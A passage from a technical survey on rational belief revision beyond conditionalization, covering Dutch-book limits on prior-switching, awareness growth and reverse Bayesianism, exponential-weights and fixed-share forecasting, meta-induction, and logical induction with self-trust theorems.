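The agent can keep α low without already knowing every model it might adopt. In Weinstein's method, when the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it specifies which future observations would make it switch models, while those observations are still improbable under its current model. For example, someone who notices that a supposedly fair coin has been alternating could decide to switch if it alternates for six more tosses. This has probability 1/64, which counts for about 1.6 percentage points toward a 5% limit. If these probabilities never add up to more than 5% along any possible history, α is at most 5% too. The agent can check the total as it goes, and it needn't know in advance what its new credences would be.

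Any Dutch book against such an agent must also include a bet that it makes before a shift and that depends on what happens after the shift. Weinstein shows that on all other bets the agent chooses as some agent that always conditionalizes would. For instance, the tester bets on single tosses like someone who believes that the coin is fair, except that if the first five tosses all land heads, every later toss will too.

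The theorem limits the guaranteed loss but not what the agent may lose by adopting a bad model. Refusing to shift can also lose money. An agent that treats the coin as fair forever is immune to Dutch books, but it will keep accepting even-money bets on tails when the coin has two heads. Next to that risk, a guaranteed loss of a few cents seems a reasonable price for being able to change one's mind. The mixer avoids both losses, so the argument for testing a prior is strong only if the agent can't list its alternatives beforehand.

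### Ranking the impossible

If the threshold is 0, the agent conditionalizes whenever it can and replaces its prior only after evidence to which it had assigned probability zero. The sure-loss formula then gives a loss of zero and places no restriction on what the agent believes next. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) describes an agent that has a ranked list of beliefs for such occasions. The agent takes the first belief on the list that gives the evidence positive probability and conditionalizes it on that evidence.

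In one example, an agent has three beliefs, in order, about how a coin will land. The first gives heads and tails equal probability. The second is that the coin comes to rest on its edge, with probability 7/8 for one part of the edge and 1/8 for another part that has worn thin. The third is that the coin lands on one of two marked spots. If the agent learns that the coin landed on neither face, it adopts the second belief. If it learns that the coin also missed the thicker part of the edge, it becomes certain that the coin landed on the worn part, and still gives no credence to the marked spots.

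Dominiak and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to Roger Myerson's conditional probability systems, which game theorists use to describe what players believe after an opponent makes a move they had ruled out. In these systems, if G is part of F and F is part of E, then

P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E),

even if E originally had probability 0.

Ortoleva's model with a threshold of 0 allows more. Suppose the three beliefs have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the agent learns only that the coin landed on neither face, the edge belief wins by 1/3 to 1/6, and the agent gives no credence to the marked spots. But if it learns that the coin also missed the thicker edge, the edge belief scores 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24, the marked spots score 1/6, and the agent becomes certain of the marked spots. A bookmaker who starts trading after the first piece of news can take 12.5 cents on the dollar from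 the agent, because its price for the worn edge, conditional on the second piece of news, will fall from $1 to nothing when that news arrives. An agent with a ranked list is safe from him until something happens that it considers impossible even after the first surprise. The ranking therefore extends the protection of conditionalization past the first surprise, but it doesn't help the agent choose a good list.

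### Doubting the source

An agent that seems to be replacing its prior after a rare signal may only be doubting the signal's source. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) give the example of a text message asking for money, which is worrying when it comes from a close relative but looks like a scam when it comes from an acquaintance.

A conditionalizer who fully trusts the stated source needs to know only how much more likely the message is if the sender is in need than if not. Suppose a relative would ask for help with probability 0.5 if in need and 0.05 otherwise, while an acquaintance would ask with probability 0.005 if in need and 0.0005 otherwise. The ratio is 10 to 1 in both cases, so a recipient whose credence that the sender is in need starts at 1/2 should raise it to 0.91 for either sender. Now suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the message came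 from a scammer, who would ask whether or not the supposed sender is in need. Her credence becomes 0.89 for the relative but only 0.59 for the acquaintance, because a request is more likely to be a scam when a genuine one is less likely.

The trusting agent responds only to the ratios between the likelihoods, not their size, a property Noor and Yang call homogeneity. They prove that an agent that gives up homogeneity but keeps their other conditions for Bayesian updating behaves as if it conditionalized on a mixture of the stated source and a fixed alternative. Unlike the tester, this agent never abandons its prior, and a bookmaker who shares its doubts can't make a Dutch book against it. The result gives a formal basis for the coin observer's method of building doubts about her eyesight into her prior. It also shares that method's limitation, since the recipient must already have thought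 of scammers.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

The best-known proposal for new concepts is the reverse Bayesianism of Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who introduced it in 2013. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it keeps the ratios between its credences in the old ones. If P is its credence function before the discovery and P⁺ its credence function afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

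P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

For example, a forecaster who has never thought of mist gives a credence of 0.4 to cold rain and 0.1 to cold snow. If mist occurs to her and she gives it 0.2, those credences fall to 0.32 and 0.08. The rule reverses conditionalization, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest. If she then learned that there would be no mist, conditionalizing would return her to 0.4 and 0.1. The rule doesn't determine how much credence mist should get, and Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, propose a further assumption to narrow the choice.

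Some discoveries also rule out old possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) describes an injured athlete who is considering a painkiller. He is sure that without the drug he will be ready to compete next year but not next month, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug would get him ready by next month. He then discovers that the drug is addictive, that it can't get him ready by next month, and that it might end his career, a possibility he hadn't considered. The revised rule preserves the ratios between his credences only for old possibilities that the discovery doesn't rule out. Only one remains in this case, so the rule doesn't constrain his new credences.

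Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. A detective may think it twice as likely that a stranger broke a window as that the owner did. When it occurs to her that the owner might be planning an insurance claim, she has good reason to change that ratio. Steele and Stefánsson therefore require the agent to keep the ratio between the probabilities of two propositions, A and B, only if both are incompatible with the new possibilities, or if supposing that one of those possibilities is true wouldn't change the ratio.

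Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no restriction of this kind will work. In one of her examples, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a credence of 0.5 each, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you kept all your old ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" would still have equal credences, and the other tenant would get 0. Steele and Stefánsson's restriction avoids this by requiring only that the landlord and Bob remain equally likely, so you could give 0.4 to each and 0.2 to the other tenant.

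Mahtani's second example has the same form as the first. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and the lion had equal credences, and Stonehenge is incompatible with both, so the restricted rule requires them to stay equal. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, your credence in heads falls to 0.4. Clearly it should stay at 0.5, and the credence for Stonehenge should come from the lion's. A rule that depends only on the form of the credences therefore can't get both examples right. Mahtani concludes that the right revision depends on attitudes you were already disposed to have towards the possibilities you hadn't considered.

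Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes instead that philosophers need to explain how an agent's set of possibilities changes before they can say which credences should carry over. If you understood from the outset that Stonehenge was a way of landing tails, you would divide your credence in tails and keep your credence in heads the same.

But dividing an old possibility can also change your credences in the others. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, imagines that you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and assign credence 1/3 each to her being liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four positions, because you would have done so if you had known of them from the start. This raises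 your credence that Jan is liberal to 1/2 and lowers your credence that she is conservative to 1/4, which violates reverse Bayesianism.

Pettigrew then takes six arguments for conditionalizing on new evidence and applies them to growing awareness, where their conclusions differ. Some place no constraint on the new credences, some support a modest constraint related to Reflection, and others support a rule so strict that he finds it implausible. He concludes that rationality constrains an agent's response to new concepts much less than its response to new evidence.

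A bookmaker who knew you were about to learn of a fourth political position could sell you a ticket that pays $1 if Jan is a conservative for 33 cents, then buy it back for 25. But he would be relying on something you didn't know. If you could foresee that your credence would fall, you would be violating Reflection, and could lower it now.

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesians don't need a special rule, because becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities one already had. On a simple version of this view, the forecaster already had some credence in "some other kind of weather", and mist gets its credence from that. She can then still update by conditionalization, but a new hypothesis can't start with more credence than she had set aside for everything she hadn't thought of. This limit is serious in Lewis's example,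 where a person notices a fourth hypothesis far better than her other three. If she had given "none of the above" a credence of 0.01, the new hypothesis couldn't start above 0.01, however well it explained what she already knew.

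## Switching between rules by their track record

Ortoleva's tester used one prior at a time and dropped it after a surprise. An agent with a list of candidate rules can instead use all of them and give more weight to those that have predicted well. The agent can score any rule that assigns a probability to each observation in advance, but a rule's estimate of its own accuracy doesn't help with this.

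### Exponential weights

The logarithmic loss of a forecast is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.9 for rain has a loss of 0.105 if it rains and 2.303 if it doesn't. An agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the candidate that did best in hindsight.

The exponential weights algorithm gives each candidate a weight proportional to

exp(−η × the candidate's total loss so far),

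and forecasts the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. The number η, called the learning rate, determines how strongly the agent reacts to differences in past performance.

Suppose a coin lands heads four times, and the agent has two candidate rules. One, the learner, is Carnap's method with λ = 2, which gave probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 to the four heads. The other always gives heads a probability of 1/2. If η is 1, the rules' weights are proportional to the products of these probabilities, 1/5 and 1/16. The learner therefore has 76% of the weight, and the agent's probability for another head is 0.75.

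Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, gives a short proof that this procedure is conditionalization. Let Pᵢ(y) be the product of the probabilities that candidate i gave to the successive outcomes in a sequence y. The candidate's total loss is −ln Pᵢ(y), so exp(−loss) is just Pᵢ(y). If the agent starts with equal weights on N candidates and η is 1, its weights are the ones Bayes' theorem prescribes. Its forecasts are those of an agent that conditionalizes on the prior (1/N) Σ Pᵢ(y). A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

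agent's loss = −ln[(1/N) Σ Pᵢ(y)] ≤ −ln[(1/N) P_best(y)] = best candidate's loss + ln N.

The regret is therefore at most ln N, however long the sequence. This bound is 0.69 for two rules and 6.9 for a thousand. In the coin example, the regret is 0.42 after four heads and 0.68 after ten.

This theorem holds on every sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm. It doesn't depend on the agent's own probabilities, unlike the theorems that Bayesians converge to the truth "with probability 1". But it only compares the agent with its candidates, and the mixture can't beat the best of them. In *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, Koolen and de Rooij (2008) warn against reading a candidate's weight as a credence that it is "true", because the candidates predict the data but don't generate them.

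The averaging is essential because an agent that always copies the current leader can do far worse than every candidate. Suppose one candidate always predicts heads, the other always predicts tails, and the agent copies the first when they are tied. If a coin lands tails, heads, tails, heads and so on for 100 tosses, the agent is wrong every time, although each candidate is right 50 times.

The guarantee can be weaker for other measures of loss. With squared error, total regret can still stay below a fixed multiple of ln N, though the agent may need to combine the forecasts differently. With absolute error, the best general guarantee for regret per round shrinks only in proportion to √(ln N / n), where n is the number of rounds.

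### When the best rule changes

Low regret against the best single rule doesn't guarantee good predictions if no single rule does well throughout. Suppose one rule assigns a 90% chance each day to the weather staying the same, and another assigns a 90% chance to it changing. The weather stays the same for 50 days and then alternates for 50. By day 50, the first rule is ahead by odds of 9⁵⁰ to 1, so the mixture keeps following it almost to the end. The mixture still has zero regret, because both rules finish with the same large loss.

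Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, set a more demanding target. They divide the sequence into segments and compare the agent with the best choice of a rule for each segment. In their fixed share algorithm, the agent first updates the weights as before. Each rule then gives up a fraction α of its weight, called the switching rate, to the others. With two rules whose updated weights are a and b, the first rule's weight for the next round is

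(1 − α) × a + α × b.

No rule's weight can now fall much below α, so a rule that has done badly can recover quickly. In the weather example, with α = 1/99, the second rule has about 1% of the weight when the weather starts to alternate. Its weight matches the first rule's after two days and reaches 89% after three.

The algorithm is also a form of conditionalization, but its prior is over sequences of rules. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to each rule starting the sequence, and 1/99 to a change of rule before each later round. The weight a is the agent's probability, after conditionalizing on today's weather, that the sequence is at the first rule today. The sequence will be at the first rule tomorrow if it is there today and doesn't change, or if it is at the second rule today and does. The formula above is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible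 sequences over 100 days, but the agent needs only one weight per rule, because all sequences at the same rule today have the same probabilities for what comes next.

In the version of *fixed share* in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010), the agent redistributes a fraction of the total weight according to the starting weights, so a rule can get back some of the weight it gave up. With two rules that start with equal weight, redistributing 2/99 in this way has the same effect as the 1/99 used here.

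The earlier proof now gives a bound on regret against any particular sequence of rules, namely minus the logarithm of its prior probability. The sequence with one change after day 50 has a prior probability of 1/2 × 1/99 × (98/99)⁹⁸, since there are 99 opportunities to change and the agent takes one of them. The bound is

ln 2 + ln 99 + 98 × ln(99/98) = 0.69 + 4.60 + 0.99 ≈ 6.3.

| Method over the 100 days | Total logarithmic loss |
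| --- | --- |
| Either rule alone | 120.4 |
| Exponential weights | 120.4 |
| Equal weights every day | 69.3 |
| Fixed share with α = 1/99 | at most 16.8 |
| Best sequence with one change | 10.5 |

An agent that gave all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences the same prior probability would use the third method. The lecture notes *Fixed Share Forecaster* show that this prior always gives the rules equal weights for the next round, whatever their records. To learn from the past, the agent has to consider some sequences more likely than others.

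The switching rate of 1/99 suits a sequence with exactly one change, but the agent would rarely know the number of changes in advance. At a rate of 1/10, the bound would be 13.3. The agent can avoid choosing a rate by putting a prior on the rate, α, and learning it too. Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* that the extra loss is the same as for learning the bias of a coin. Koolen and de Rooij bound this loss by 1 + ½ ln n over n rounds, or 3.3 over 100 rounds, but learning the rate makes the running time grow with the square of the number of rounds.

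### Changing rules without a Dutch book

An agent that uses fixed share may switch between rules as often as the evidence suggests. With two rules and five changes in 100 rounds, the best switching rate gives a bound of about 20.5. Yet a bookmaker can't make a Dutch book against this agent, even if he knows all its rules, weights and switching rate, because its prior already included the possibility of each change and it only ever conditionalizes on that prior. In this respect it does better than Ortoleva's tester, who takes a small but certain loss when she changes her prior.

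The candidate rules needn't conditionalize. The halfway rule, for example, gives a probability of 3/4 to a first head and, after seeing one, 19/24 to a second. An observer who follows the rule can be exploited because her initial credences give two heads a probability of 5/8, but her planned forecasts multiply to 19/32. An agent that uses the halfway rule only as a source of forecasts can take 19/32 as that rule's probability for two heads. The agent's credences about the tosses are then coherent, because it never adopts the 5/8.

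This protection depends on the agent using the mixture for all its bets on the observations, including those about the distant future. If it sets its odds on tomorrow's weather with the mixture but uses its favourite rule for next month's, Lewis's bookmaker can exploit the difference. As with any switch planned in advance, the agent is still following a single update rule. A candidate rule that wasn't on its list raises the same problems as a new concept.

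### Using the theorems to justify induction

David Hume argued that the past success of induction can't justify it, because the argument from past to future success is itself inductive. Someone who always expects the opposite of what has usually happened could just as well argue that his method will succeed because it has failed so far. Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction will work if anything does. If the frequency of an event settles down in the long run, the straight rule, which takes the frequency observed so far as its estimate, will find it. Reichenbach thought no method can succeed if the frequency doesn't settle down, but a clairvoyant could perfectly predict such a sequence.

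Gerhard Schurz deals with the clairvoyant by applying induction to methods as well as to events. If a clairvoyant has been predicting better than scientists, an agent that weights methods by their success will come to rely on the clairvoyant. Schurz calls this meta-induction. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, sets out the argument in two steps. The first is a theorem. If scores per round lie between 0 and 1 and the loss function is convex (so that averaging forecasts never does worse than the average of their losses), a version of exponential weights falls short of the best of N methods by at most

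1.77 × √(ln N / n)

per round. For two methods this is about 0.15 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000. The second step is the observation that scientific induction has predicted better than its rivals so far, so meta-induction currently favours it. Schurz considers this argument non-circular because the theorem makes no assumption about what the world is like.

The theorem doesn't imply that the most successful method will stay successful. If science began to fail tomorrow and astrology to succeed, meta-induction would at first repeat science's errors and then switch to astrology. The theorem limits only the total shortfall, which can be small even when every available method predicts badly. Schurz accepts this, and claims that meta-induction is optimal, not that it is reliable. No a priori argument could show that it is reliable, because there are possible worlds in which no method works.

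Sterkenburg therefore thinks that the argument can justify following science for now, but not as a permanent policy. Even this requires a stronger premise, that science has done well enough to have almost all the weight. If science had 60% and astrology 40%, the optimal forecast would blend the two. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz answers the related objection that the argument relies on an untenable assumption about how closely the two methods approximate each other. He replies that a much weaker assumption is enough.

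Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that, loosely speaking, one learning method beats another on as many priors as it loses on. In the simplest case, the next outcome is heads in half of all possible continuations and tails in the other half. A forecast of p for heads then has an average absolute error of ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½, whatever p is. Schurz replies that averaging over all sequences amounts to adopting a prior on which learning is impossible, and that averaging over all priors only repeats the assumption at a higher level. He seems right that Wolpert's result doesn't contradict the theorem, since a bound that holds on every sequence doesn't depend on how one averages them. But the result means that the theorem gives no reason to expect meta-induction to be more accurate on average, unless one already thinks that some sequences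 are more likely than others.

### Which methods are in the pool?

Meta-induction is optimal only among methods whose forecasts and records the agent can obtain. Schurz calls these methods accessible, and argues that a method nobody can consult is irrelevant to what anyone should believe. He also recommends looking for better methods, because meta-induction can't make good forecasts out of bad ones. A method whose forecasts take too long to compute is inaccessible too. This is one reason theories of limited reasoners test those reasoners with betting strategies that can be computed efficiently.

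People also keep inventing new methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that Schurz needs a form of optimality that covers an expanding pool of methods. If the pool is infinite, the agent can't give every method the same positive weight. If it gives them unequal weights, its bound against a method with starting weight w is ln(1/w), so no single bound covers the whole pool.

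*Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends the theorem to pools that grow less than exponentially with time. The formula for a fixed pool suggests why exponential growth is too fast. With n² methods after n rounds, ln N / n shrinks towards zero, but with 2ⁿ methods it stays at 0.69, so the bound never improves. The article also covers some infinite pools, provided that when methods making the same predictions are grouped together, the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

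In Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, for any future date there is a method that predicts exactly as science does until then and the opposite afterwards. All of these methods have the same track record as science today, so the record can't separate them from it. Schurz's first reply is that nobody has actually used such methods, although he grants that one could add them to the pool and score them. His second reply, which resembles fixed share, is that the agent can track only the basic methods and still have vanishing regret per round against every sequence that switches between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

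This keeps the agent from falling far behind a Goodman method if the world does change, but it doesn't show that the world won't change tomorrow. Under fixed share with α = 1/99, a sequence of rules that switches tomorrow starts with odds of 98 to 1 against it, compared with one that carries on as before. With two rules and α = 1/2, the odds are even and past success makes no difference. If the best rule never changes, the low rate guarantees that the agent falls at most 1.7 behind it over 100 rounds, compared with 69.3 for the high rate. The low rate's guarantee is worse if the best rule changes almost every day. An agent that prefers the low rate has decided which sequences of rules it most wants to keep up with, and it can't base that decision on its track record so far without some prior over switching rates.

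## Reasoners who cannot compute all the consequences of their beliefs

Meta-induction can't use a method whose forecasts take too long to compute, and an agent's own credences are limited in the same way. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, because it hasn't worked out the digit and there are ten possibilities. A bookmaker who knows the digit can profit, as he could with any theorem the agent hasn't proved. The agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 for 10 cents. The bookmaker buys the ticket if the digit is a 7, gaining 90 cents, and sells it otherwise, gaining 10 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the agent would have to know every logical truth to be safe from all such bookmakers.

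The agent could also work out the digit itself, and its credence would then jump to 1 or 0 without any new observation. Conditionalization can't describe this change, because it starts from coherent credences. The digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent agent that was certain of the axioms would already have had a credence of 1 or 0.

One response is to count only losses that are sure as far as the agent can tell. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, takes this idea from Ian Hacking and extends it to updating, so that an agent can conditionalize on what it learns by reasoning. In his example, a student uses a truth table to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in all four rows. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.8 that the law is true in every row, and 0.05 for each row that it fails only there. Each row she completes rules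 out the possibility that the law fails in that row. If she conditionalizes, her credence that it is true in every row rises to 0.84, 0.89, 0.94 and finally 1.

Hacking's standard explains how someone can be rational and still uncertain about logic, but it is weak. She can have a credence of 0.9 in each of two claims that exclude each other, if she has never noticed that they do. She can also give a credence of 0.4 to each of a long series of theorems, correct each one only when she sees the proof, and never learn from the pattern. Pettigrew applies Good's theorem on free evidence to thinking, and concludes that an agent with unlimited time and memory should know all of logic. Agents with limited time and memory need a standard between that and Hacking's.

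### Updating from incoherent credences

People's credences are often incoherent, and conditionalization is defined only for coherent ones. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, ask how an incoherent agent should respond to evidence. In their example, Jane and Clara each have a credence of 0.4 that A and B are both true, 0.4 that B is true and A false, 0.9 in B and 0.1 in its negation. The first two credences should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.8. Suppose a ticket on a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker can buy tickets on the first two claims from each woman for 40 cents apiece and sell her a ticket on B for 90 cents. The payoffs cancel whatever happens, so each woman loses 10 cents. With stakes of at most $1 per bet, this is the largest sure loss the bookmaker can inflict. It also equals the smallest total change that would make her credences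 coherent.

Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A if she learns B, while Clara plans to have 0.3. A bookmaker can treat each plan as a price for a bet on A conditional on B, as in Lewis's argument. Jane's plan leaves her largest sure loss at 10 cents, but Clara's raises hers to 23 cents. An agent satisfies what De Bona and Staffel call tolerant conditionalization if its plans don't increase its sure loss. It can do this by finding the coherent credences nearest its own and conditionalizing them on the evidence. Several sets of coherent credences may be equally near, so in this example any planned credence in A from 4/9 to 5/9 satisfies the condition.

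An incoherent agent's own conditional credences can be a bad guide to updating. Suppose Jane's credence in the negation of B were 0.2, and her conditional credence in A given B were 4/9, which is her credence in A and B together (0.4) divided by her credence in B (0.9), as the usual definition requires. A plan to adopt 4/9 on learning B would still add about 4 cents to her sure loss, and only a plan to adopt 0.5 would add nothing.

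De Bona and Staffel don't consider tolerant conditionalization a requirement of rationality, because an agent that discovers which mistake made it incoherent should correct that mistake, even if this takes it further from its old credences. They also don't offer it as a procedure for people to follow. To find the nearest coherent credences, an agent has to know which sentences imply or exclude which others, and limited reasoners often don't know this.

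### Sentences as assets

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a computable agent can meet. It treats each sentence of a formal language as an asset whose shares are worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence in a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell shares of φ that day.

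The reasoner learns logical facts from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences in which each set contains the one before. For example, the set for day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. Such a world may be logically impossible. For example, until the deductive process settles the 87,653rd digit of π, that digit is 7 in some plausible worlds and 3 in others.

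A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at today's prices, based on all prices so far. The amounts it trades must vary continuously with those prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². It exploits the agent if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

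A bookmaker who has computed one digit of π can still take 90 cents from a logical inductor, because the logical induction criterion rules out only efficient strategies that win without limit while keeping possible losses bounded.

The logical induction criterion counts a trader as exploiting the agent if it profits from a price that swings back and forth forever, even if the agent considered such swings impossible, because the criterion measures profits by what the deductive process has proved. The price of every sentence must therefore converge. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting prices also obey the probability axioms. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ by itself. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5 for shares that are worth at least $10 in every plausible world once the deductive process has proved "φ or ψ".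 If the prices never changed, the trader could do this every day.

Traders also prevent a logical inductor from settling on a probability of 0 for a sentence that the axioms don't refute. As the price falls towards 0, a trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit, and there is always a plausible world in which they all pay out.

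### A series of theorems at 40 cents

Suppose a program writes down one sentence a day, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and all of them are theorems. The agent always prices the newest one at 40 cents, and the proof of φₙ arrives on day 10n. A trader buys a share of φ₁ on day 1. When the proof arrives on day 10, the share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has made 60 cents. It then buys a share of φ₁₀, which pays on day 100, and continues in this way.

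| Day | Purchases proved so far | Profit on them | Net worth if the newest share is worthless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | $0 | −$0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| 100 | 2 | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3 | $1.80 | $1.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | $3.60 | $3.20 |

The trader exploits the agent because its profit has no upper limit and, by waiting, it never risks more than 40 cents. A trader that bought a share every day would have spent $400 by day 1,000, when only the first 100 sentences would have proofs. In a plausible world where the other 900 were false, it would be down $300. Its possible losses would keep growing, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the agent, even though every share it bought would eventually pay.

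The traders in the actual proofs are a little more complicated. They don't always have time to run the whole deductive process, so they run as many steps as they can and may find a proof late. The amount they trade also has to change continuously with the price. For example, a trader might buy a whole share at 90 cents or less, none at 95 cents or more, and part of a share in between.

A trader can use this strategy however slowly the proofs arrive, and against any price that keeps dropping below some fixed level short of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a logical inductor's price Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. For large enough n, a logical inductor will be confident by day n that the output on input n is one of those three, long before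 anyone could finish running the program. If the sentences look random to every efficient method, the price tends to the frequency with which they are true. So if remote digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the right credence that such a digit is a 7 is about 0.1.

### Finding the prices

To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues pool all the efficiently computable traders into one and choose prices at which the pool can't gain. A program can list these traders, and the first n on the list are active on day n. Each has a copy for every whole-dollar budget, and the algorithm scales down a copy's trades if they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which limits the pool's total losses to $2. If any trader could exploit the agent, one of its copies could too, and so could the pool.

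The method sets prices at a fixed point of a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. Because the pool's trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. If the pool would buy 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the fixed point is 70 cents, where it doesn't trade. If it would buy one share whatever the price, the fixed point is $1.

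The algorithm finds fractions close enough to the fixed point that the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The pool therefore never gains more than $1 in total, so no trader can exploit the agent.

Unlike the candidate rules in the exponential weights algorithm, traders don't have to forecast anything. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the other without predicting whether φ is true.

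### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor can have credences about its own future prices, because its formal language can describe the program that computes them. Let m = f(n) be a later day, where a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Let Xₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of definitions of quantities between 0 and 1. Eₙ(Xₙ) is the agent's expectation of Xₙ on day n, which it calculates from its prices for sentences of the form "Xₙ is greater than i/n". The theorem on expected future expectations is

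Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)),

where ≈ means that the difference tends to 0 as n grows. Similarly, for an efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

In the long run, a logical inductor satisfies the averaged form of Reflection, even though it can't compute in advance what its later beliefs will be.

The self-trust theorem is closer to van Fraassen's conditional formula. Choose a threshold pₙ and a positive margin δₙ. Let Wₙ be 0 if the later price Pₘ(φₙ) is at most pₙ, 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ, and (Pₘ(φₙ) − pₙ)/δₙ in between. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

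Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Wₙ),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to 0. The sentences and margins must form efficiently computable sequences, and the thresholds can also depend continuously on the market's prices. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later have a credence above 0.95 in φₙ, its credence in φₙ on that supposition is at least 0.95.

The theorem needs a weight that rises gradually because some sentences refer to the agent's own prices. A method due to Kurt Gödel produces a sentence χₙ that is true exactly if its own price on day m is below 0.5. If the agent supposes that the price will be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that χₙ is false, but exact trust would require a credence of at least 0.5 in χₙ. If the weight jumped from 0 to 1 at a price of 0.5, the inequality would fail. The left side would be 0, because χₙ is false whenever the weight is 1. The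 right side would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the agent gives a probability of about 1/2 to the price being at least 0.5.

Traders with discontinuous strategies could also leave the market without a stable price for χₙ, because they would buy at any price below 0.5, where χₙ would be true, and sell at any other price. Continuous traders shift gradually from buying to selling, so at some price they do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price tends to 0.5, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. If the gradual weight starts at 0.5, Wₙ and both sides of the inequality are therefore close to 0. If the threshold is 0.4 and the margin is 0.05, Wₙ is 1, and the agent's credence of about 0.5 in χₙ is above the required 0.4. The agent can trust its future price when it supposes only an approximate value, while still recognising that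 the exact value would reveal whether χₙ is true.

These theorems concern the agent's credences, and whether it would also keep its own decision rule is a separate question.

### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees concern the long run. If someone replaces a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with other computable prices, the result is still a logical inductor. If a trader could exploit the altered market, a copy with the altered prices written into its program could exploit the original, because its trades on the altered days would change its total profit by only a finite amount. The criterion therefore allows almost any credences for the first million days, and no one can tell from a finite record of prices whether an agent satisfies it.

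There is also no computable limit on how long an agent may take to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is at or below one of these levels after the corresponding day. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 1, so this check would eventually rule it out. But no general method can decide which sentences are theorems in a theory that can describe all computations.

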